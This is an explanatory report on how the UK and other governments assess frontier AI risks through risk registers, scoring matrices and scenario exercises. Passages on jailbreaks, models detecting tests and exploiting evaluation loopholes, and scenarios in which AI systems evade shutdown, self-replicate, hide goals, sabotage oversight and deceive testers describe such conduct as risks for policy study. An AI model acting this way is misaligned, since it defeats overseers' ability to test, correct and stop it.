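# How governments assess the risks of advanced AI to the distribution of power, trust in information, public safety and international security

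## What governments assess, and who does the assessing

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. National governments now assess what severe harm such systems could do, how likely that harm is and what would limit it. Some of the offices doing this work also assess the risks of floods, pandemics and terrorism. Most of the work on AI concerns four risks: that it could concentrate power in a few hands, reduce people's trust in information, endanger public safety, and make conflict between states more likely or more destructive.

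### Terms

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text or other data well. Training takes computing power, or compute, which is often counted in operations. Many companies keep their weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, which lets the companies watch for misuse and cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

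An AI agent is a system that takes many steps toward a goal, such as browsing the web or sending emails, with little human supervision. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop them.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). Systemic risk is the chance of harm that spreads through a whole society, market or infrastructure, though EU law defines the term more narrowly.

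British emergency planners also distinguish between acute and chronic risks. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, defines an acute risk as a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a cyberattack on a water supply. A chronic risk is a continuing pressure that weakens a country over years and makes acute events more likely or worse, as climate change does with storms. AI can pose both kinds of risk, and some of the harms that worry officials most would happen within hours. However, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the 2025 National Risk Register, the government's published list of serious risks to the country, refers to AI as a chronic risk.

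### Four risks that pull against each other

Concentration of power is the gathering of economic, political or military control in a few firms, states or people, beyond effective checks. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* reports that in 2023 two companies controlled 70–90% of the UK market for cloud computing, one of the main sources of compute for AI developers.

People can lose trust in information by believing false things or by no longer believing true ones. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* cites an experiment in which readers could identify text written by GPT-3, an early language model, only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. By then, news organisations were worried that audiences would dismiss real footage as fake.

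On public safety, officials focus on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the tools they already had. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their testers could not rule out meaningful uplift to novices trying to make biological weapons. International security concerns what states do to one another with the same technology. According to the same report, security analysts at AI companies have found state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations.

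A change that reduces one of these risks can increase another. If capable open-weight models become cheap, a hospital or ministry no longer has to depend on two or three foreign suppliers, so power becomes less concentrated. But a criminal gang can get the same model, cheaply remove its safety features and run it where no company can monitor it, so public safety worsens. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five imagined futures for British policymakers, describes this trade-off. In its Open Frontier scenario, many firms and countries compete at the frontier by 2030 and middle-sized powers depend less on the United States, but malicious use spreads because attackers generally outpace defenders. Power is still partly concentrated in that scenario, because most of the world outside the US and Europe has come to rely on Chinese systems.

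The trade-off is reversed in Take-Off, another of the five scenarios. Leading developers have stopped publishing model weights, partly to limit misuse, and a single American partnership of government and companies holds extreme power. The Government Office for Science gives no odds for either scenario, so they are evidence only of how the risks connect.

Remedies can also concentrate power. Watermarks that identify AI-made content might help readers decide what to trust, but the UK government warned in 2023 that running them could require new verification bodies that include the major companies, which would concentrate power further.

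### Who does the assessing

Emergency planners know what a country can withstand. The Cabinet Office's register covers acute risks and notes what responders would need if each one occurred. The office leaves chronic risks out to keep the register usable, and assesses 26 of them, including AI, separately with the Government Office for Science. Planners understand power grids and hospitals well, but their work doesn't involve examining how AI models work internally.

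Government science offices summarise what researchers know and where they disagree. The UK's Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for the government paper *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The paper acknowledges that anyone without access to models in development would struggle to keep track of what those models could do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including harmful things, under stated conditions. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but noted that it is not a regulator. The institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee early access to new models or disclosure of incidents, and does not oblige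 anyone to act when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

Intelligence agencies watch the people who might misuse AI. Sir Ken McCallum, head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, has described rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. Agencies can learn of intentions that no test of a model would reveal, but outsiders cannot check most of what they learn. Competition authorities have better public evidence, but on a narrower question. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, the source of the cloud figure above, looks at market shares and at how hard customers find it to switch suppliers, but market shares are poor evidence of political or military control.

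Parliamentary committees cannot test AI systems, but they can have witnesses respond to each other's evidence in public. On 13 October 2026, the business committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

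Hardly anyone combines these views. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many British regulators address some AI harms, but no single body coordinates their work. The report by Bengio and colleagues comes closest to a shared international assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report synthesises existing research and does not recommend policy.

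### The UK's 2023 discussion paper

The UK government wrote *Frontier AI* so that countries attending its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 would start from a shared account of the technology. It published the Government Office for Science's study as an annex. Eight outside reviewers commented on the main paper, including Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the international report. The government stressed that the paper was not policy and that the reviewers had not endorsed it.

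Officials sorted the harms into three groups. One was misuse, in which someone with bad intent uses AI for help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation. The UK government thought the 2023 models gave such people limited extra help, but that this help was likely to grow.

Societal harms can occur without malicious intent. They include large amounts of unreliable information, disruption of the labour market, and bias that models learn from their training data and reproduce in decisions about jobs, loans or health care.

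People could lose control of AI in two ways. They might hand over one decision after another because AI is cheaper or better, until taking control back becomes too difficult. Or AI systems might act to reduce human control, if they were both disposed to do so and able to overcome countermeasures. According to the paper, experts disagreed sharply about this risk. Many thought the likelihood very low, and many others thought the loss could be permanent and catastrophic.

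Above all three groups the government placed an "overarching risk", the loss of trust in the technology itself and of its trustworthiness. Its reasoning started from the benefits. Frontier AI promised new drugs, cleaner transport and higher productivity, and if the public came to distrust it, present and future generations would go without them for good. Acting on the other risks was therefore a way to keep the benefits within reach. (Distrust of AI is a separate matter from distrust of information, which the paper lists among the societal harms.)

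This reads more like a statement of priorities than a finding. Officials offered no evidence that distrust would be permanent, and they ranked it above a loss of control, which might be permanent. The idea has still lasted. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that the UK will get the most from AI only if individuals, businesses and public institutions trust it.

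### The OECD's ten risks

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, compiled its list differently. According to an OECD (2024) meeting summary, its Expert Group on AI Futures identified 38 possible risks through research, discussion and a survey of the group's members, then cut them to ten. The OECD published the results that November in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024). The table lists the ten risks as they appear in the OECD's *AI's potential futures* and shows how the UK paper treats them.

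| OECD priority risk | Treatment in the UK's 2023 paper |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated cyber threats | Misuse |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Misuse if deliberate, societal harm if not |
| Competitive race dynamics | Background factor: weak incentives to invest in safety |
| Misaligned objectives | Background factor, and a route to loss of control |
| Excessive power concentration | Background factor: market power |
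| Incidents and disasters in critical systems | No heading; some examples under other risks |
| Invasive surveillance and loss of privacy | A passing mention under market power |
| Government incapacity to keep up | A remark on the lack of capacity to check models |
| Opacity and lack of accountability | Background factor: developers cannot explain their models |
| Worsening inequality | No heading; job disruption and bias come closest |

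The OECD and British assessments differ most on power. The OECD describes a few companies in a few countries dominating AI research and the computing infrastructure behind it. It adds that some experts fear these companies could turn market control into political power, possibly leading to widespread surveillance or authoritarian rule. In 2023, British officials saw some of this and mentioned an erosion of democratic norms, but they classed market concentration as a condition that might aggravate other risks rather than as a risk itself. By 2025 they had moved somewhat closer to the OECD, giving the dominance of global technology companies its own entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

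The OECD's list also has a gap, since none of its ten headings is for biological or chemical weapons, which the British paper put first under misuse.

### Why ordinary risk assessment fits AI badly

Neither list includes probabilities, with good reason. Flood planners have decades of river levels to use, but AI has caused no catastrophe on the scale that these assessments consider, so there is no past frequency for estimating a future one. The Government Office for Science distinguishes uncertainty from risk because more data and calculation do not resolve an uncertainty.

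The experts whom the office consulted in 2023 disagreed widely about when the first artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that matches people across most mental tasks, would arrive. Their estimates ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. The UK government wrote in the same annex that it had too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, and that many experts considered one highly unlikely. Emergency planners can do very little with these two statements, although both can be true.

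AI also changes faster than governments can publish assessments of it. In 2023 British officials described agents that got stuck in loops and failed at most tasks. The research group METR tracks the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. The Government Office for Science reported that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and noted early signs that it could rise to weeks. The office wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026.

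Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Criminals and hostile states study the safeguards on AI models and get past them with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model ignores its rules. A verdict that a model is safe may therefore hold only until somebody finds a new jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

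AI companies hold evidence that governments need to assess risks, including unreleased models, training data and records of misuse. Even the finding that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations is based on the companies' own analyses. The UK government said in 2023 that a reputation for powerful models attracts investment, and that such incentives were highly likely to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. Three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no statutory power to require access to a model and no rule requiring companies to report incidents.

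## How national risk registers score AI

Emergency planners compare dangers as different as floods and bombings by scoring each for likelihood and for impact. The UK government publishes its scores in the National Risk Register, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. None of the editions issued in 2023, 2025 and 2026 has a scored entry for AI. Officials class AI as a chronic risk, and they assess chronic risks by another method. They keep a separate register of AI risks, which ministers promised in 2024 to publish.

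### From a risk to a score

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* describes the method. Officials first ask experts in government, universities and industry what could go badly wrong. They aim for a representative range of risks rather than a complete list, so that plans for common consequences, such as mass casualties or disrupted services, will also help in an emergency that nobody listed.

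One department then takes charge of each risk. Its staff write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. In the pandemic scenario in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), for instance, an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill.

Next the department estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. Staff can use data and models for storms or rail accidents. For attacks, analysts weigh the intent and capability of possible attackers and the vulnerability of their targets, then turn the three judgements into one percentage, though the register contains no formula for this.

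The department scores impact from 0 to 5 in each of seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, people's behaviour and international relations. It then combines the results into one overall score. The table gives the likelihood bands and, as examples of impact, the bands for deaths and economic cost.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
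|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each step up in likelihood is roughly a fivefold increase, so when officials moved disruption to global oil trade routes from 2 to 3 in 2025, they judged it about five times as likely as before. A score of 4 means a chance of 5–25%, which British intelligence analysts call "highly unlikely" in their standard vocabulary. The top band starts at only 25% because officials regard everything in the assessment as fairly improbable.

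Panels of specialists from inside and outside government then check the scores for inconsistencies and weak evidence. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), an independent chair leads each panel.

Finally, officials plot the risks on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. In the entry for an individual risk, lines extending from the plotted point show how uncertain officials are. They plot some sensitive risks only as a group average. Cyber attacks on infrastructure form one such group, so readers can't tell from the main matrix whether officials worry more about attacks on gas pipelines or on hospitals.

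### A cyber attack on a water company

In 2023 that group had nine members, including attacks on electricity, gas, transport and health care (UK government, *Cyber attacks on infrastructure*, 2023). Officials added water in July 2026, after reports of attacks on the sector.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises the new scenario. Someone breaks into a water company's operational technology, the computers that run its physical equipment, and installs destructive malware. Staff can no longer monitor or control their systems. A large population loses water and sewage services, some people die, and recovery takes several months. Officials put the likelihood at 5–25%, a score of 4, and the impact at moderate, a score of 3. A moderate impact means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

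An attacker could do all this without AI, but AI could make it more likely. The UK government writes in its 2026 guide that AI can automate cyber attacks, speed them up and lower the barrier to entry. Under the method, these effects count as an increase in attackers' capability.

An example with invented numbers shows how this would affect the score. Suppose a dozen groups want to carry out the attack, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding within two years. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, which scores a 4, as in the register. If AI tools give 24 more groups the same 1% chance, the chance that at least one of the 36 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%, and the score rises to 5.

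Nobody knows the true figure for each group, though, and 1% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The next table goes back to a dozen groups, with an assumed 100 deaths per successful attack.

| Each group's chance over two years | Chance of at least one attack | Likelihood score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 3 | About 1 |
| 1% | 11% | 4 | 11 |
| 10% | 72% | 5 | 72 |

Expected deaths rise about sixtyfold from the first row to the last, while the point on the matrix moves two squares. A tenfold error in the estimated probability can also move it two squares, since an attack with a 6% chance scores 4 and one with a 0.6% chance scores 2. Analysts who disagreed only about how much AI helps could honestly arrive at either score.

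Planners do have figures on smaller incidents. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) cites reports of cyberattacks on water systems in at least seven American states that month. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, describes a system whose operators had to stop pumping at one station for a time and run things by hand. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% had links to states. These counts are good evidence of intent but much weaker evidence about the full scenario, because running a pumping station by hand is far less serious than a city going without reliable water for months.

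The length of the assessment period also affects the score. A steady 11% chance over two years becomes about 26% over five, which would score 5. If a cyber attack assessed over two years and a storm assessed over five have the same percentage likelihood, the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any given year. The government nevertheless presents the common scale as a way to compare risks like for like.

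The choice of scenario matters at least as much. In the same 2026 edition, officials raised the impact of a general failure of water infrastructure to 5 (catastrophic) after analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than they had expected. A cyber attack could in principle cause the same failure but scores two points lower, presumably because officials wrote a milder scenario for it.

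### Rare, extreme and linked risks

Water risks are fairly easy to score with a risk matrix. Matrices work less well for events that are rare, extreme or linked to one another, and the AI risks that worry people most can be all three.

The matrix gives a one-in-a-thousand event the same likelihood score as a one-in-a-million event, and an accident that kills 1,100 people the same impact score as a catastrophe that kills several million. A hypothetical AI catastrophe that has a 0.1% probability and would kill a million people has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths, about ninety times that of the 11% water attack. The catastrophe scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, while the water attack scores 4 and 3. Multiplying the two scores would rank the water attack higher, by 12 to 5.

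Such an event might never appear in the matrix, because officials discard highly unlikely variations when they write the scenario. COVID-19 showed the danger of planning for a single scenario. Before 2023 the government planned for a pandemic that resembled influenza and assumed that much of the plan would apply to other respiratory diseases. It now uses more varied scenarios, which the Cabinet Office says cover all five routes by which diseases spread.

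Links between risks are harder to account for, because each risk gets its own score. A national power cut can quickly shut down water, sewage, fuel and communications. The calculation above assumed that a dozen groups would act independently, but if they all used the same AI model and found the same flaw in software that many water companies share, the attacks could happen at the same time. The expected toll would then be far larger than a scenario about one company allows for.

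Planners can reasonably reply that they use the register to prepare, not to forecast. A hospital without water needs tankers and bottled water whether a person or an AI model wrote the malware. If the tankers are ready, an error in the likelihood score does limited harm. Officials can also show very wide uncertainty. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they put the chance of a mass digital outage, a new risk, at between 1% and more than 25%, and its impact at between moderate and catastrophic. They have also sought outside criticism. The Emergency Planning College's *UK Resilience Lessons Digest* (2023), which the Cabinet Office commissioned, includes lessons from the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the method.

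The reply is convincing for AI harms that resemble emergencies the country already prepares for, but much less so for loss of control. Stockpiles and response teams could deal with some of the consequences. Officials would also have to find the AI systems, cut off their compute and work with the foreign companies that built them, and no government will learn to do that by preparing for floods.

### AI as a chronic risk

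The foreword to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* named AI among the technologies transforming the world. But the government classed AI as a chronic risk, and it had stopped including chronic risks in the register after the 2020 edition.

The likelihood scale suits an event that either happens or doesn't happen within two or five years, but not a change that is already under way. The chance that AI will have some effect on fraud, employment or disinformation by 2030 is close to 100%, and there will be no particular day on which the emergency services have to respond to it, so a percentage would be of no use to planners.

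But AI is also hard to classify as a chronic risk. In its 2025 register, the UK government acknowledges that advances in AI have implications for both chronic and acute risks. Its two examples, more disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, would both develop slowly. Loss of control could also develop slowly, or it could arrive as an emergency.

The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, groups 26 risks under seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. Only 25 have a full assessment, because the government was still reviewing its analysis of end-to-end encryption. For each of those 25, officials gathered published research and had academics and other departments challenge it. They then used workshops and existing scenarios to imagine how the risk might develop, and mapped its effects on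 other risks.

The AI entry runs to four pages and concentrates on frontier models. Officials describe biased decisions, poisoned training data, fraud, child sexual abuse material and easier cyber attacks. They warn that automation could disrupt a range of industries and reduce income tax receipts. They think that in the short term, AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, especially among people who lose their jobs, and open-source models could help less sophisticated criminals. They are unsure how many jobs will disappear in the longer term, and whether an arms race will make it harder for countries to agree on controlling misuse. The entry omits loss of control, which the government had discussed at length in its Bletchley paper less than two years earlier.

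Officials drew a diagram with arrows from AI to seven other risks instead of giving AI a score. Two of the seven are acute risks: cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For the second, officials note that someone might use frontier AI to design a bioweapon. They drew similar diagrams for the other chronic risks and counted the links. Threats from hostile states had the most, including direct effects on 11 acute risks.

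Counting links can help identify a policy that would address several problems at once, but it can't replace a score, because the arrow from AI to fraud looks the same as the arrow from AI to bioweapons. A minister dividing a budget between AI and antimicrobial resistance, another of the 26 risks, could learn from the analysis how each might do harm, but not which is likely to do more harm.

The UK government suggests that organisations use its analysis of chronic risks in workshops, by combining several risks and following the result over 20 years or more. In its example, AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and severe. Companies try to hire more people to defend their networks, but there aren't enough skilled workers, so many stay exposed. This example describes how AI might cause harm more realistically than any single entry in the main register, but it doesn't give emergency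 planners a numerical score.

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* goes out of date quickly. Officials can reassess acute risks as often as they need to, but they describe this analysis as a snapshot and plan to replace it before the end of the current Parliament. The most prominent figure in its AI entry, that the compute used to train models doubles every three to four months, was two years old on publication.

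### The register of July 2026

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026. It has 95 entries, seven of them new. The new entries cover an attack on water infrastructure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a widespread digital failure, serious disruption to the criminal justice system, accidental damage to the gas transmission network, and interference in democracy.

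AI may contribute to several of these risks, but none is an AI risk in its own right. Defence Online (2026) reports that the update reflects how AI is making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. But officials still class AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

At every update of the risk register, the department responsible for an acute risk must give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with it and make it worse. This is a sensible way to handle AI-assisted cyber attacks, because cyber attacks already have an entry and AI changes their likelihood or impact.

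However, the public cannot see how large that change is. The 5–25% likelihood given for an attack on the water system might include a large allowance for AI or none, and outside experts have no way to check. The approach also works only for risks that already have an entry in the register. If an AI system escaped human control without help from a terrorist or a hostile state, it would not be clear which department was responsible.

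### The separate AI risk register

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, Dan Jarvis (2026) did not promise to include them but pointed to an AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which covers the full range of AI risks to the UK, including these scenarios.

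The department created this register in 2023, and a team to run it, the Central AI Risk Function. Outsiders cannot read the register, so what the public knows about it comes mostly from other written answers. According to Saqib Bhatti (2024), then a minister in the department, it lists individual AI risks and outlines the likelihood and impact of each. In another answer, Bhatti said that the team considers what models can do, how developers release them, who uses them, and where existing protections leave gaps. The team also identifies an owner for each risk elsewhere in government.

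Bhatti confirmed in February 2024 that the government had committed to publishing the register and would start asking for evidence on its contents that spring. When a member of Parliament asked how many risks were on it, the department did not give a number (Parallel Parliament). The government changed that summer, and in December Lord Vallance (2024) said only that ministers were considering how best to engage the public on AI risks. Jarvis gave no publication date in 2026 either.

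This matters most for loss of control, where experts disagree so sharply that the estimate would benefit more than most from outside challenge. Researchers could ask which scenario and period officials had in mind, and whether they had updated the score as models improved. Parliament can confirm that officials have considered the risk, but without the document it cannot judge how well they did so.

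Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to misuse a model could help someone do it. But officials already get around this problem in the national register by averaging the scores of sensitive risks, and they could publish a likelihood band for loss of control without describing the scenario. The UK Health Security Agency also publishes its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which covers the likelihood and impact of infectious diseases and other health emergencies in more detail than the national register.

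MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* reports that AI policy is moving to the Cabinet Office, which runs the national register. If the AI register moves too, the Cabinet Office will hold both and will find it harder to justify leaving the most serious AI scenarios out of the national assessment on the ground that another department is responsible for them.

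### Assessments in other countries

Agencies in the United States, Canada and Ireland have taken another approach, studying the threat to one sector or from one technology without ranking it against risks such as floods and pandemics.

American officials divide the work by sector. An executive order makes the Environmental Protection Agency responsible for the cyber security of water systems. In April 2026 the agency joined others in warning that groups affiliated with Iran were targeting technology common in drinking water and wastewater plants, according to the Government Accountability Office. A warning like this is more useful to a plant manager than a score of 4 on a national risk matrix because it identifies the attackers and the equipment they are targeting.

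The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has also assessed the threat to water systems, one of ten sectors that Canada treats as critical infrastructure. It lists damage to public confidence as a possible harm, along with damage to health, the environment and the economy.

*AI risk assessment 2026* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, asks public bodies to use its findings as a baseline for judging their own exposure. It singles out AI agents, which can hold powerful login credentials and act on a large scale, as an emerging risk. Its first recommendations are to set rules for using AI, including tools staff have already adopted informally, and to identify the data and systems most in need of protection.

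The British method helps a government choose between preparing for a pandemic and preparing for a cyber attack, while these narrower assessments offer little help with that choice. But the British register has no entry for the danger that an AI agent inside a ministry, with access to citizens' records, does something nobody intended, and the Irish centre has given officials practical advice about it.

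## How governments use scenarios and expert judgement

Officials can't plot a risk on a matrix without a defensible estimate of its likelihood, and they don't have one for loss of control. They still have to sign contracts, train staff and write laws. They can write scenarios, which are detailed accounts of several different futures, and check whether a policy would work in each. They can also ask experts for numerical estimates and look at how far the experts disagree. The UK has published two sets of AI scenarios, along with a forecast with specific dates that is now old enough to check.

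### How 32 futures became five

The scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) date from 2023, when officials consulted more than 70 experts. They began by choosing five critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both very important and very hard to predict. These were how capable AI will become, who will own it and have access to it, how safe it will be, how widely people will use it, and how far countries will cooperate.

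For each uncertainty, officials described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, possible futures.

Many of the 32 futures make little sense, so officials checked whether each outcome of one uncertainty could occur alongside each outcome of the others, 40 pairs in all. This method is called morphological analysis. If officials decided, for example, that very weak AI could not also be in use everywhere, that would remove eight futures, because the other three uncertainties could still go either way. The actual checks left 13 futures. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and officials wrote a narrative for each.

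The vote did not select for likelihood, so a probable but dull future could easily miss the list. Officials also deliberately left out any largely favourable future, because they wanted to give policymakers problems to solve. Treating the five scenarios as a fair sample of what might happen would therefore make readers too pessimistic. Members of the public who discussed the scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits, perhaps partly because none of the scenarios was largely favourable.

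The Government Office for Science also acknowledged that it had worked quickly to be ready for the Bletchley summit and might have missed some evidence.

### The scenarios of June 2026

For the new edition, the Government Office for Science kept the uncertainties largely unchanged but split one after reviewers pointed out that how widely firms use AI and how many jobs it replaces are separate questions. Officials now score six uncertainties from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores in the five narratives.

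| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The ends of the scale mark the limits of what officials consider plausible by 2030. A capability score of 1 still means AI that is substantially better than in 2026, and a security score of 5 still allows some malicious use. A high score isn't always desirable, since a 5 for labour displacement means AI replaces large numbers of workers.

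The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI but differ in what companies and governments do with it. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms mainly use AI to produce more, and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, unemployment rises to recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad.

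Slow progress doesn't guarantee safety either. In the Open Frontier scenario, capability scores only 1, yet operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, evade shutdown and run many copies of themselves. Loss of control occurs in two of the five scenarios, and AI outperforms human experts across the board in only one of those two.

Six uncertainties with five possible scores each would give 15,625 combinations. Officials describe five of these as scenarios, without estimating how likely they are. Officials assume in all five that the UK government adopts no new policies, so that a department can add its own policies and see what changes.

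Take-Off is the most extreme of the five scenarios. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all mental tasks, partly because AI has automated the research that improves AI. The American partnership that controls these systems is in an arms race with China. During training, the leading system has acquired goals that nobody intended, including resisting human control. It hides these goals and secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but such incidents look isolated and the fixes seem to work.

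Meanwhile, the economy grows as fast as it did in the boom after the Second World War. Only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs. Managers still sign off on important decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. Officials write that, in the most extreme case, an existential threat could arise after 2030.

The concealment is the most troubling part of the Take-Off scenario for anyone using it as a warning, because a minister would see the same occasional faults, prompt repairs and strong growth as in a world where AI was safe.

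### Testing one policy in two futures

The Government Office for Science suggests that a department test its policy against each scenario in turn. Officials ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. For example, a department could do this for a proposed law requiring developers to let AISI test every new model before its release in the UK.

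In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies in many countries would have to comply with the law, and Western regulation has little influence over the leading Chinese systems. AISI could test open-weight models thoroughly because anyone can download them, but a criminal could also download them and remove the safeguards the day after AISI finished testing. The law would work on cooperative firms but do little to stop the people most likely to cause harm.

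Take-Off has only one leading developer, so officials would know whom to regulate. But the US government controls access to the model. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including the UK, get limited access several months after it does, and the public gets access several months after that. AISI would have time to test a model before its public release, but American agencies would already have been using it for months. The model is also skilled at deception, so it might well pass AISI's tests by misleading the testers.

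The law has serious gaps in both futures, for different reasons. Officials might therefore add a second measure, such as limiting what AI systems may control in hospitals and power grids and ensuring that staff can still run both by hand. That would help against the runaway agents in Open Frontier and the AI systems with hidden goals in Take-Off, but it would also cost money and slow down adoption. Officials can learn this without knowing how likely either future is.

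They can also choose scenarios from which they learn little. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, it used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and treated very capable AI as a given, because it thought the main question for the health service was how to use such AI and who would capture the value. Staff then tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. The choice was reasonable given recent progress in AI, but the exercise could not show what would happen if hospitals reorganised around AI that arrived later than promised.

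### Canada's national security exercise

Canadian officials started from a more alarming set of futures. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers, industry representatives and others met in Ottawa for a day on 26 March 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted the meeting with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank.

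Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the organisers combined three variables. AI capabilities could follow one of five paths, from a stall to exponential growth. People could either control AI reliably or not. The frontier could have many developers, a few, or only one. The organisers chose five of the 30 possible combinations as scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | Assumption | Main danger |
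|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little progress after 2026 | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced AI that still falls short of people on some key abilities | Adopting AI too slowly or too fast |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | Catastrophic war |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | At least one superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction |

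Superintelligence, or ASI, here means AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all mental tasks. The organisers favoured extreme futures because they thought governments neglected them. They thought it highly unlikely that anyone could control a superintelligence built so soon, but they included two scenarios in which someone does because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. This is a good use of the method because it shows that serious dangers remain even if a plan's most doubtful assumption holds.

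The main finding was that governments should start preparing for AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities within five years. A subtler finding, from Precarious Precipice, was that a country that adopts AI slowly may fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, while one that adopts it quickly may come to depend on unreliable systems, and its people may gradually lose their influence over decisions. No country can easily stay at a safe level of adoption alone, because its competitors face the same pressure.

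Cass-Beggs and da Mota relay recommendations for arms control agreements, stronger checks on whoever controls advanced AI, and a halt to building human-level AI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. They also want emergency plans for a rogue system. The plans might include destroying the data centre where it runs or shutting down much of the internet, so governments would need backups that work without computers.

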